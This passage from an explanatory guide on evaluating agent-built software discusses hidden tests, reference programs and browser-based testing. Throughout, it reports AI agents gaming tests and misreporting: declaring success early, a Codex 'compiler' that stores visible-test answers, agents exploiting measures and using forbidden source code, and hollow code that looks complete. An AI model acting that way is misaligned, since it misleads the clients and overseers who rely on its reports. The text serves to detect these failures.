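Many false reports come from agents that stop too early. Lin found that a single agent working on the browser often stopped and announced success when it was far from finished. Luan reports that in the gdal experiment, the agent working alone judged its work complete while it still had time and budget left, but it had reproduced only 36% of the program's behaviour.

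With a separate validator, the score on the same task reached 90%. The validator wrote its own checks before the work began and could not relax them to suit what the builder produced. A third agent decided when to ship. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the best solo run by any model on gdal reached 58.5%, and Factory ran each condition only once. With Fable 5, the method raised the median score across the 24 tasks from 56.7% to 89.3%, but it also increased the running time from 8.5 hours to 96.

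Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in a March 2026 engineering post by Prithvi Rajasekaran. Agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of itself. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on criteria for "done", including 27 for a game's level editor alone. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and failed the stage if any score fell below a threshold.

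The first evaluators were too lenient. They found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. They also tested only the obvious paths, so they missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read their logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote their instructions. After several rounds their grading was reasonable, though they still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

The evaluator was still useful. When an agent working alone built a game-making tool, the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The version built with a planner and an evaluator was playable, but cost over twenty times as much. In a later music program, the evaluator detected that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. With a newer model, Rajasekaran found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks that the builder already handled reliably.

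A second agent can be a poor judge. When BOBA's ten models reviewed finished code, they were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. This was a hard test, since every wrong implementation had already got past the agent that wrote it. Still, an evaluator that only reviews the code may add very little, so it makes sense to have it use the product, as Rajasekaran's did.

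Cursor tried a judge agent and removed it to keep the system simple. The lead agent then began to claim completion too early, among other problems. Lin blames these problems on the lead agent having too many jobs, including planning, coding, reviewing and deciding when to stop. The final design separated planning from coding without bringing back the judge, so a separate judge is not the only remedy.

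The checker must also decide how much to tell the builder. In BOBA, telling the builder only "verification failed" after each failed request, and giving it one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing tests in a single round worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message, but it also shows the builder exactly which cases to fix. Luan's validator kept its cases private and described the missing features instead. At the club, the evaluator could report that the app allows double bookings without saying which court and hour she tried.

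## Testing behaviour with tests the agent has not seen

Suppose the agent delivers the club's app with its own tests for booking and cancelling, and they all pass. The evaluator then has two members request court three for Saturday at ten at the same moment, and both receive a confirmation. The app checked the slot for the second member before it had saved the first member's booking, so it found the slot free both times and saved both bookings. Tests that make one booking at a time never produce this order of events, so adding more of them would not reveal the bug.

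The evaluator's test adds no requirement, because criterion 9 already ruled out double bookings.

### Designing the hidden tests

The agent's own tests are a good place to start. The evaluator can keep the feature that a test covers and combine it with another feature, change the data, or send input that the app ought to refuse. For the invented club, she might write these:

| The agent's test | The evaluator's hidden test | Criteria |
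|---|---|---|
| A member books a free court | Two members request the same court and hour at the same moment | 9 |
| A member cancels a booking | A second member books the freed hour, and the first presses "cancel" again on an old page | 14, 16 |
| The manager sees a payment | A member pays, the server restarts, and the manager opens the page | 8, 12 |
| A member books court one for tomorrow morning | A member named O'Brien books court six for the last hour of the last day open to bookings | 2, 3 |
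| None | A member requests an hour that has already passed | 13 |
| None | A member changes the booking number in the page's address to somebody else's and cancels | 14 |

The second test catches an app that uses only the court and hour to find the booking to cancel, without checking who made it. When the first member presses "cancel" again, such an app deletes the second member's booking.

Twenty criteria form 190 pairs, but in most pairs the two criteria have little to do with each other. Faults are more likely where two features read or change the same record, so the evaluator begins with booking and cancelling, which both change the timetable. She can choose names, courts and dates after delivery, so that the agent could not have written the code to fit them.

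After sending bad input, she checks the state of the app. The app may refuse a booking for a past hour with a message, a greyed-out button or an error page. Any of these meets the criterion as long as the timetable contains no new booking.

The simultaneous test needs to be repeated many times, because the two requests may not collide every time. The app fails the criterion if any attempt produces a double booking. If a faulty app double-books in one attempt out of twenty, a single attempt misses the fault 95% of the time, but the chance that sixty independent attempts all miss it is less than 5% (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

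### How far visible tests overstate the result

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much worse agents do when the tests combine features. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a specification, some starter code and visible tests that each exercise one feature. After the agent finishes, the researchers run hidden tests that combine the same features. The reference version passes both sets, so one program can satisfy both.

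The measure is a subtraction. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes, the gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 percentage points. This gap is meaningful only if the hidden tests add no requirements. Zhao and colleagues state that the specification requires every combination they test.

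Every model scored nearly full marks on the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests with each of three search strategies controlling its attempts. Weaker models had larger gaps on average. A client who saw only the visible scores would have thought the strong and weak models were about equally good.

The gap also grows with the size of the program, though less predictably than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so the figure describes bad runs, not typical ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the fit (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks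 above 25,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of interactions between features, which rises much faster than the number of features. Their study design probably contributes too, because the short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the long programs have about nine times as much code. An agent building a large program therefore had far less feedback per line, and it is hard to tell how much of the growth would remain if the number of visible tests had grown in proportion to the code.

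More working time did not reliably close the gap, which persisted at every stage of the search, and the most severe cases often got worse. The paper reprints an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. After ten steps, their success rate was 26 points higher on the measure they could see than in realistic use, and after a hundred steps it was 58 points higher. The researchers also had the agent review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the measure. When it did this after each apparent improvement, false improvements fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of ten algorithm problems.

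### What happens when the visible tests get better

Showing the agent some combined tests as well does not reliably narrow the gap. Zhao and colleagues first added tests of several features together, then tests about as hard as the hidden ones, and left the hidden tests unchanged. On a task to build an SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 with the first addition. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

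The database result suggests that the agent could do the work but had no signal that it needed to. However, that result rests on only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points. For the compiler, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger set of tests imposed conflicting requirements on code whose parts depended heavily on one another.

The evaluator can still use the remedy between rounds. Once she has found the double booking and told the builder about it, she can add a test for simultaneous requests to the visible set. She then needs a new hidden test for the next delivery, perhaps one in which a member books a court while another is cancelling it.

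Two individual programs from the study show how different the causes of a large gap can be. One is another SQL database. SQL is a language for querying databases, in which JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY gathers rows that share a value, and HAVING filters those groups. The agent wrote a separate piece of code for each command. Every piece passed its own tests, so the program scored 100% on the visible set.

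A hidden test then joined a table of employees to a table of departments, grouped the result by a column from the second table and filtered the groups. The grouping code could not find that column because the joining code had no way to pass it on. The program got 35% on the hidden tests, 65 points lower than on the tests the agent had seen. To fix this, the agent would have to change the design of the whole program so that all the commands share a record of the tables and columns in use.

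The other program was supposed to be a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran each visible test program through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the program it receives, looks up the fingerprint in the table and produces code that prints the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

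Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program surrounding the agent selected versions by their visible score, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table. A client who tells an agent to keep trying until the tests pass is selecting in a similar way.

### Claude's C Compiler on someone else's tests

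Zhao and colleagues also ran their compiler tests on a well-known C compiler that was not built for their benchmark. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it over two weeks in early 2026 for just under $20,000. It can build a bootable version of the Linux kernel and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL.

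The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's 46 visible tests and 83.3% of its 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, so it mostly avoided the database's problem. Most of its failures came from 61 tests that contain invalid programs. It accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a variable defined twice in the same scope, and a "break" outside any loop, all of which GCC rejects.

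The researchers took 150 of the 299 hidden tests from the GCC torture suite, a collection of difficult programs that the agents had used during development, so half of the tests were not really hidden from this compiler. It scored 83.3%, which means it failed about 50 tests. If it passed all 150 torture tests, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. In that case, allowing for the few combined tests it missed, it must have accepted something like 48 of the 61 invalid programs.

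The missing checks rarely matter to someone building Linux, because other compilers have already accepted that code. But a programmer writing new code relies on the compiler to catch mistakes and would soon find this one unsuitable. The C standard requires a compiler to report errors of this kind, and Carlini had asked for compatibility with GCC, so the tests do not seem to add new requirements.

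The two accounts of the project disagree on several points.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Carlini |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 186,000 lines | 100,000 lines |
| Human role | Continuous supervision | No active intervention while the agents worked |
| GCC torture suite | Passes in full | 99% on most test suites, including this one |
| Tests used in development | The torture suite only | Several test suites and real programs |

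Carlini planned to let the agents keep making changes after publication, so the researchers may have tested a later and larger version. Carlini's own account of the human role is more detailed and more convincing. He did not sit with the agents, but he spent most of his effort on their tests, watching for mistakes and adding new tests to catch them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even careful human-guided development leaves a gap. Here the human guidance went into the tests, so a kind of failure that the tests never covered was unlikely to be noticed.

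Carlini lists other limitations that a test suite score would not reveal. The compiler produces slow code and cannot build every project. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, which Carlini describes as cheating. It had no reliable assembler or linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, so the demonstration used GCC's. An evaluator who tested it on a machine with GCC installed might never notice this dependence on GCC. Carlini also warns that with autonomous agents it is "easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

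Despite this, the compiler is a real one. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, creator of the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

### Whether "reward hacking" is the right name

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the goal the score stands for. The lookup table is a clear example, but such deliberate exploits are rare in their own case studies. Far more often, the program's features don't work together or it mishandles unusual cases. They describe the database with separate commands as "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

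An honest builder can easily produce a positive gap. Suppose each of three features works in 90% of the situations where it will be used, and the builder has fixed every failure that the visible tests exposed, so the visible score is 100%. If the remaining faults are independent, a hidden test that needs all three features passes about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which leaves a gap of about 27 points.

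Claude's C Compiler also fits the name poorly, because its agents never saw SpecBench's visible tests and so could not have gamed them. Zhao and colleagues themselves attribute the compiler's gap to the structure of the test suite used in development.

Their choice of words has some merit, because the definition they build on concerns what happens when an optimiser pursues an imperfect measure, and it does not require intent. An agent that writes separate code for each database command because each command has its own test has, in a sense, designed the program around the tests. The search that discarded the real compiler also optimised for the wrong thing without anyone intending it. But better visible tests failed to close the gap on several tasks, so the agent's incentives cannot be the whole explanation, and some of these programs are also hard to write.

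It seems better to say that Δ measures how far the visible tests overstate what the program can do. To find out why, an evaluator has to look at the failures. A double-booked court is a bug the builder can probably fix, but a table of stored answers gives her reason to distrust everything else in the delivery.

Even on this reading, a small gap alone does not show that a program works. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some of the compilers in the study had no gap because they did not work at all. Reports should always give the hidden score alongside the gap.

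### Comparing the product with a program that already works

When the client wants a replacement for an existing program, the old program is an unusually good oracle. The evaluator can give the old and new programs the same input and compare what they do, even in cases that the old program's documentation doesn't cover. Luan's gdal experiment was a job of this kind.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a benchmark of 200 tasks. The agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, and the user documentation. It must write new source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language and with any internal design. The programs range from small command-line tools to the media converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. All 248,853 tests, a median of 770 per task, are hidden from the agent.

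A language-model agent wrote those tests, which raises the question of who tests the tests. This agent could read the original source code. It ran the program on varied inputs, recorded the results as expected outputs, and measured which lines of the source its tests had caused to run, adding more where it found lines they had missed. Several filters followed:

- An automatic checker flagged weak tests for revision, such as those that looked only at whether the program had exited normally, searched for a very short piece of text, or accepted any of several outcomes.
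- The researchers discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time.
- They also discarded any test that a dummy program could pass, since such a test can't tell a working product from an empty one.

The second filter removes false fails and the third removes some false passes, but neither shows that the tests cover everything important. To check coverage, Yang and colleagues compared the share of source lines run by their tests with the share run by the original developers' tests. The shares were often close, at 82% for both on the data tool jq and 62% against 65% on the PHP interpreter. This is a weak standard, though, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

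They also audited the tests for unfair demands. No test used an option that the documentation left out. In five tasks the output could plausibly have depended on details such as how a computer rounds decimals, but none of the tests checked those details. The researchers argue that the agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the original program. In principle it can, but it has to think of the right input. A program might treat one particular word in a file name differently from all others, and nobody would find that out by sensible probing.

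None of the nine models tested in May 2026 passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

Behavioural tests also can't show how the agent matched the original program's behaviour. An agent could pass every test by wrapping the original program in a thin layer of new code. ProgramBench's instructions, reprinted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), forbid this, as well as looking up the source code or installing the original tool. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access while still forbidding these shortcuts, and had nine language-model judges read each log. The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 20% for two other models and 1% for the smallest, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger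 models, so the researchers went back to blocking the internet.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines hidden tests with code review for the same reason. The tests count for 80% of the score. The review counts for the other 20% and checks for forbidden libraries and solutions that exploit the tests. A client's request can also include rules about which libraries to use, and an agent may pass every test without using the library it was told to use.

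### Correcting the tests after release

Filters that check tests one at a time can miss faults in the suite as a whole. Vetto audited the original release and then built *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks on the same pattern. It was meant to correct duplicated tests, faulty task environments, opportunities to cheat, and unfair demands.

Duplicate tests distort a score even when every test is correct. If sixty of a hundred hidden tests for the club's app each opened the login page slightly differently, an app that could only log members in would score 60%. In Vetto's process, five models make up to fifteen separate attempts to describe a program's behaviour in tests. The tests must pass on the original program, fail on a dummy and give stable results. A later stage merges tests that repeat one another, so that extra attempts broaden the suite without counting the same behaviour repeatedly.

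Other agents inspect each task for leaks of the original source and try to get a high score without doing the work. When an agent finds a fault it can fix, it makes a limited repair and the task goes through the same checks again. A person reviews the task after repeated failures, and people make the final decision on every task.

The evaluator at the club has no original program on which her tests must pass, but she can follow the rest of the procedure. Her dummy could be a page that replies "Success" to every request. If her double-booking test passes on that page, it is checking the message and not the timetable. She can also disable the check for taken courts in a copy of the delivered app and confirm that the test now fails. When the real app fails a test, she repeats the steps by hand before blaming the builder, since nothing else rules out a mistake in the test. She needs some care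 when filtering out tests with unstable results. A test whose results vary on a correct program is a bad test, but one that varies only on the delivered app may have exposed a collision between two members' requests.

### MirrorCode and the value of examples

*MirrorCode* uses the same idea with a different balance between visible and hidden tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed it with METR, which evaluates AI models. The agent must rebuild one of 25 command-line programs, which it can run but whose code it cannot read. It can check its work against the visible tests at any time. *MirrorCode* hides an average of 34% of the tests, enough that a program that only stores the answers to the visible ones cannot pass.

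A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same text as the original on every test, including the hidden ones. To rule out wrappers around the original program, Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate machine without that program and compares the outputs there. In a trial where the makers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.7 led the first full results, from June 2026, with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI has since moved to a harder leaderboard that drops the small programs, keeps 15 medium and large ones, and requires each in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each attempt is limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. Its scores are not directly comparable with the June figures.

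The same model thus solved more than half of one benchmark and none of the other, although both require every test to pass. ProgramBench allowed six hours and 1,000 steps, and Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per task. One of the largest MirrorCode runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. MirrorCode's agents could also see most of the tests, and the two benchmarks contain different programs. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed to the gap, so neither figure is a general measure of whether agents can rebuild software.

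One MirrorCode program, gotree, is a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Its best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. It failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates, so the task strictly counts as unsolved, though most users would probably never notice the failure.

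The agents may have seen the original source code during training, since the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents had rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others that did. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't exclude some effect. Yang and colleagues tested for the same problem by requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original's. Two Claude models did worse, while three GPT models improved, possibly because the new language suited them better.

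A reference program can also help locate a fault. When Carlini's agents tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and gave only the remainder to the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that remainder. If it failed, the agents could hand more files back to GCC until they isolated the cause. They still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

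### Products with no model to copy

Comparing a new program with a reference program shows only whether the two behave alike. If the reference has a bug, the new program fails unless it reproduces that bug. This test is appropriate when other software depends on the old behaviour, but it would be wrong for a club that is replacing its booking system because the old one sometimes loses payments.

The club in the running example, like most people who ask an agent for something new, has no existing product to use as a reference. Another club's app would be a poor reference because it reflects that club's answers to the open questions, so every difference would look like a fault. But the evaluator may find a reference for one part of the product. If the manager recorded last season's payments in a spreadsheet, she can enter them in the app and check whether both list the same members as paid.

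She can also use partial oracles that compare one result with another. Booking a court and then cancelling should leave the timetable as it was. Two members who book different courts should get the same result whichever books first. These checks find faults, but they cannot show whether members would understand the timetable or whether the payment page has the information the manager asked for.

AgentSWE, in which agents build or extend other agents, has no reference solutions either. For each of these tasks, Wang and colleagues hold back six cases, including combinations of capabilities missing from the two examples the builder sees. Since more than one output can be correct, a language model grades each run from 0 to 100 against a rubric derived from the requirement. A run scores zero if the delivered agent does not start, takes too long or produces no usable output.

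When builders created agents from scratch, those that finished with at least 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The best builder averaged 19.1 on creation tasks, and the best on editing tasks scored 31.6. In a third group of tasks, builders had to improve a working agent towards a measurable target. No builder closed more than 5% of the remaining distance to the target on average, and only 13 of 25 runs produced a better agent than the one they started with.

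The fall from 90 to about 10 is larger than almost anything in SpecBench, but the two benchmarks measure slightly different things. SpecBench's visible tests cover the individual features, so a fall there suggests that the builder had trouble combining them. AgentSWE's two examples show only a small part of what the requirement asks for, so a builder that stops once it satisfies them has left most of the job undone, even if everything it built works. In the logs, Wang and colleagues found that some builders fitted their work to the examples and others delivered code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran.

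Giving the builders more examples, explicitly telling them to test, and allowing more time for each case all changed the scores. But scores on the hidden tests stayed low, even though the builders had the full written requirement from the start.

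## Testing the product through its user interface

ProgramBench and MirrorCode can run the same tests on every submission because each submission must accept the same commands and produce the same output as the original program. The tennis club's request doesn't specify commands or output, so each builder chooses different pages, labels and buttons. An evaluator who wants one set of tests for any booking app therefore has to use the app as a member would.

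### Why scripted tests break

Testers usually automate website tests with a script for a tool such as Playwright, which makes a browser follow fixed instructions. The script finds each element with a selector, a pattern that matches the element's name, type or position. A script that looks for an element named `reserve-button` fails both builders' apps even if they work, because members click a grid cell in the first app and pick a court from a menu in the second.

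The evaluator could have a language model write a new script for each app, but the model may get the selectors wrong. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes an agent that wrote such scripts and ran two tests on each of ten working and ten broken apps. It correctly reported failures in all 20 tests of the broken apps, but it also reported failures in 5 of the 20 tests of the working ones. In three of those five, the agent had written a Playwright selector that matched nothing on the page, and the test timed out.

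Vibe Code Bench faced the same problem. It could have specified which names and addresses every builder should use, but no ordinary client writes such a request. As Krishnan put it, "the structures that enabled determinism reduced realism". Vibe Code Bench tried generating unit tests and Playwright scripts for each finished app, then settled on a browser agent, an AI agent that operates a web application by looking, clicking and typing. The evaluator can tell the agent to "book court three for tomorrow at ten" and leave it to find the grid or menu.

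Clicking the controls matters because a page can look right even when they don't work. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 coding systems complete page designs to turn into working applications. On web applications, the systems averaged 0.642 out of 1 for putting controls where the design showed them and 0.543 for making them respond correctly.

The same study found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the web apps it audited. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the designs have about 325 annotated controls per app and the automatic probe agreed with human judges only 88% of the time. If the probe wrongly failed 1% of working controls, an app with 200 working controls would still have an 87% chance of having at least one marked unresponsive (1 − 0.99^200).

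### From a written workflow to a score

A workflow for the club's app might have these ten steps:

1. Log in as a member.
2. Open tomorrow's timetable.
3. Check that court three is free at ten.
4. Book it.
5. Check that the app confirms the right court and hour.
6. Check that the timetable now shows court three as taken at ten.
7. Check that court four is still free at ten.
8. Try to book court three at ten again, and check that the app refuses.
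9. Visit another page of the app, return to the timetable, and check that the booking is still there.
10. Reload the page and check once more.

None of the steps mentions a button or a layout, so the evaluator can use the same list for both builders' apps.

The tester first deploys the app from the delivered files. In the pipeline that Tran and colleagues describe, the app has three minutes to start and fails every workflow if it never becomes reachable.

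Each workflow then begins in a fresh browser session with its own accounts and data, so that nothing left over from one can affect another. At the club, each workflow also needs its own court and hour. If two workflows tried to book court three at ten, the second would fail because the app correctly rejects double bookings.

The browser agent looks at the page, chooses an action and checks the result, repeating this for up to 100 actions per workflow. It marks each step as passed or failed. If it runs out of time or returns no usable verdict, the whole workflow fails, even if the app worked correctly.

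In the version that Tran and colleagues published in March 2026, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps passed. An app's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over all the apps it built.

The tester also has to be able to perform the workflows. In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), agents extend a web app through ten successive requests, and a browser agent tests it after each one. Research engineers inspected about 200 test runs and ruled out any test that needed hovering, dragging, sliders or keyboard navigation, because the browser agent could only click and type. If members of the club move a booking by dragging it across the timetable, a person should test that part.

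### What Vibe Code Bench found

Vibe Code Bench pairs its 100 specifications with 964 workflows containing 10,131 steps. Agents have five hours to build each app and can use a real database, a test email server and the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. Tran and colleagues evaluated 16 models on half of the specifications in early 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%, and the weakest model scored 1.2%.

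Scores have risen much higher since then. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the current leaderboard, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. The comparison probably understates the improvement, because the grading became stricter in November. All scores fell when Vals AI regraded existing apps under the new rules.

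Among apps built by the five best models in the March study, 12.8% scored zero and 8.8% scored 100%, so an average of 60% doesn't mean a typical app was 60% finished. Better models scored higher mostly because they produced fewer complete failures.

Payments made the task much harder. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on apps that needed no outside service and 29.6% on those that needed both email and payments, though there were only seven of the latter. The second builder's version of the club's app, which takes card payments from members, is therefore riskier than the first's.

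Tran and colleagues also classified the failed workflows in apps that had started successfully. The examples from the club are invented.

| Type of failure | Share | Example at the club |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% | Nobody can cancel a booking |
| Sign-up, login or roles | 20.4% | The manager cannot reach the payment view |
| The app blocks a permitted action | 14.8% | A member with a valid login cannot book |
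| Display or navigation | 6.0% | The timetable never appears |
| Wrong data or server logic | 1.9% | A booking lands on the wrong day |
| Other | 10.2% | |

Almost half of these failures are features that the specification required but the agent never built. An evaluator who explores the finished app without her list of criteria can easily overlook a missing feature, since there is nothing on the screen to click.

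The 1.9% figure for wrong data is probably too low. The browser agent sees only data that appears on the screen, and if a missing login page stops a workflow, the agent can't find a wrong date later in it.

Agents that tested their own apps more tended to do better. Across the 16 models, the number of browser uses per app correlated with accuracy at 0.72, and the correlation held after controlling for how long each model worked. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per app and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and scored 37.9%. The amount of file editing was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.09).

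This doesn't prove that browser testing caused the better results, because a more capable model may do more of everything useful. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find bugs in interactive software, provides some experimental evidence. Its standard instructions include a line telling agents to test in the browser like a real user. Without that line, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser on only 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6, although the browser was still installed. Luna's pass rate fell from 42.0% to 39.5%, a difference of five tasks, and GLM's from 43.5% to 31.5%. The line is easy to add, so the club's evaluator may as well ask for it in the builder's instructions.

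### How far to trust the browser agent

To compare the browser agent with human testers, Tran and colleagues had three models each build the same six applications. Two people from a pool of three tested each of the 18 apps by hand, without knowing which model had built it. The testers covered 1,401 distinct steps. The researchers then ran the browser agent on the same apps, controlled by each of four language models in turn.

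| Testers compared | Steps on which they agreed |
|---|---|
| Pairs of human reviewers | 88.6% to 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reviewers | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the reviewers | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reviewers | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 and the reviewers | 36.1% |

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with the human reviewers almost as much as people agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers less often than a coin toss would have (about half the time), so something must have biased its verdicts, but Tran and colleagues don't explain what. It cost $0.09 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may often have given up before finding the feature. GPT-5.2 was one of the better builders in the same study, so a model that builds apps well doesn't necessarily test them well.

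An evaluator can guard against this by testing her browser agent before relying on it. She runs a few workflows by hand, including one on the copy of the app that she broke to check her hidden tests, and compares her verdicts with the agent's.

Even with 86.4% agreement, a ten-step workflow would have only a 23% chance of containing no disagreements if they were independent (0.864^10). They probably cluster on a few confusing pages, which would make the true figure higher. The human testers also made mistakes. Krishnan reports that the agent sometimes kept looking and found a feature that a tester had marked as absent.

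In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from building and how much from grading. Three models built six apps five times each, and the browser agent graded each version once. They then graded one set of finished apps five times. Building accounted for 92.5% of the variation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

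So someone choosing between agents should spend money on more builds rather than more grading. The five builds by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19.4%, yet the set of its apps used for regrading averaged 37.6%, so a single build can be very misleading about a model. The club's evaluator has only one app to judge, and repeating the test will mostly give her the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

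Changing the judge is a better check. Nukrai and colleagues regraded all their runs with judges from three other companies. The scores shifted, but each new judge reversed the order of only two or three of 28 pairs of models. This is more reassuring for someone ranking models than for the club, which needs to know whether one particular app is good enough.

### One failed step in ten

Suppose two apps go through the ten-step workflow for the club. The first sends a confirmation for "10 pm" instead of "10 am", although the timetable shows the right hour. It fails step 5 and passes the rest. The second keeps the booking only in the open page's memory and never sends it to the server. Everything looks right until the reload, so it fails only step 10.

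Both apps score 90% and pass the workflow under the March rule, even though one has a text error that a builder can fix in a minute and the other can't take bookings.

Krishnan explains that the makers based the 90% threshold on how often human testers agreed with one another. If people disagree about one step in ten, requiring a perfect score will fail many good apps. But the threshold doesn't take into account which steps fail, so an app can pass even if it fails a step that no two people would disagree about.

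The strictness of the 90% threshold also depends on how finely the author divides the workflow. With nine steps or fewer, a single failure brings the score below 90%, so every step has to pass. With ten to nineteen, the app may fail one. The ten published workflows for Zeeter, the sample social network, have six to eleven steps, and only three allow a failure. An author could turn a failing result into a pass by splitting "log in" into "type the name", "type the password" and "press the button".

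Version 1.1.1 of the benchmark, released on 23 November 2026, dropped the threshold and requires every step to pass. To avoid failing apps for the tester's mistakes, a second model reviews each failed step against the screenshots, the state of the page and the agent's actions. A failure counts only if that evidence supports it. Vals AI also repaired or removed steps that were impossible or ambiguous. Grading now costs about $2 per app, while Krishnan put it at $10 to $20 in November 2025.

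This is a clear improvement, and it would fail the app that loses bookings. But the second model reviews only failures, so it can't catch a step that the browser agent wrongly passed. The stricter rule also fails the app with the wrong message, so the two apps still get the same result. An evaluator who has to advise the club should decide in advance which steps are essential, and report both the score and which step failed.

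### Checking that the booking was saved

The reload in step 10 catches an app that keeps bookings only in the open page, but it misses one that uses the browser to store them on the member's own device, where they survive a reload. Such an app will seem to work for the member who made the bookings, but no other member will see them.

The evaluator can rule this out by logging in as a second member, which has to be done from a different browser or device. The published Zeeter workflows often switch between two accounts, but they do so within a single browser session. An app that stored every account and post in that browser could pass all of these workflows and still be useless as a social network.

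A third possibility is that the server holds the bookings in its own memory and loses them when it restarts, which criterion 12 forbids. The checks separate the four cases:

| Where the app keeps the booking | First member reloads the page | Second member looks from another browser | Second member looks again after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the open page | Gone | Absent | Absent |
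| Storage in the first member's browser | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Memory of the server | Present | Present | Gone |
| Database | Present | Present | Present |

The manager's login needs its own check because one part of an app can save a change that never appears in another. Nukrai and colleagues classified failed tests for four models and found that in 7% to 12% of them, the app accepted an action but its data or other pages didn't update. In apps built by the weakest of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5, each page often kept its own copy of the data. In the club's app, a member's payment might show on her own page while the manager's list still shows her as unpaid.

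Finally, the evaluator can inspect the database. After one booking, she should find one new record with the right member, court and hour. This can reveal faults that don't show on screen at first, such as one click that created two bookings, or a payment recorded against the wrong member. An hour stored in the wrong time zone may look right until the clocks change. But every builder organises the database differently, so she can't reuse this check across apps as she can a workflow. It makes sense to reserve it for bookings, cancellations and payments.

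A record in the database doesn't replace the other checks either. The app may write it correctly and then never read it.

### Letting agents write the tests too

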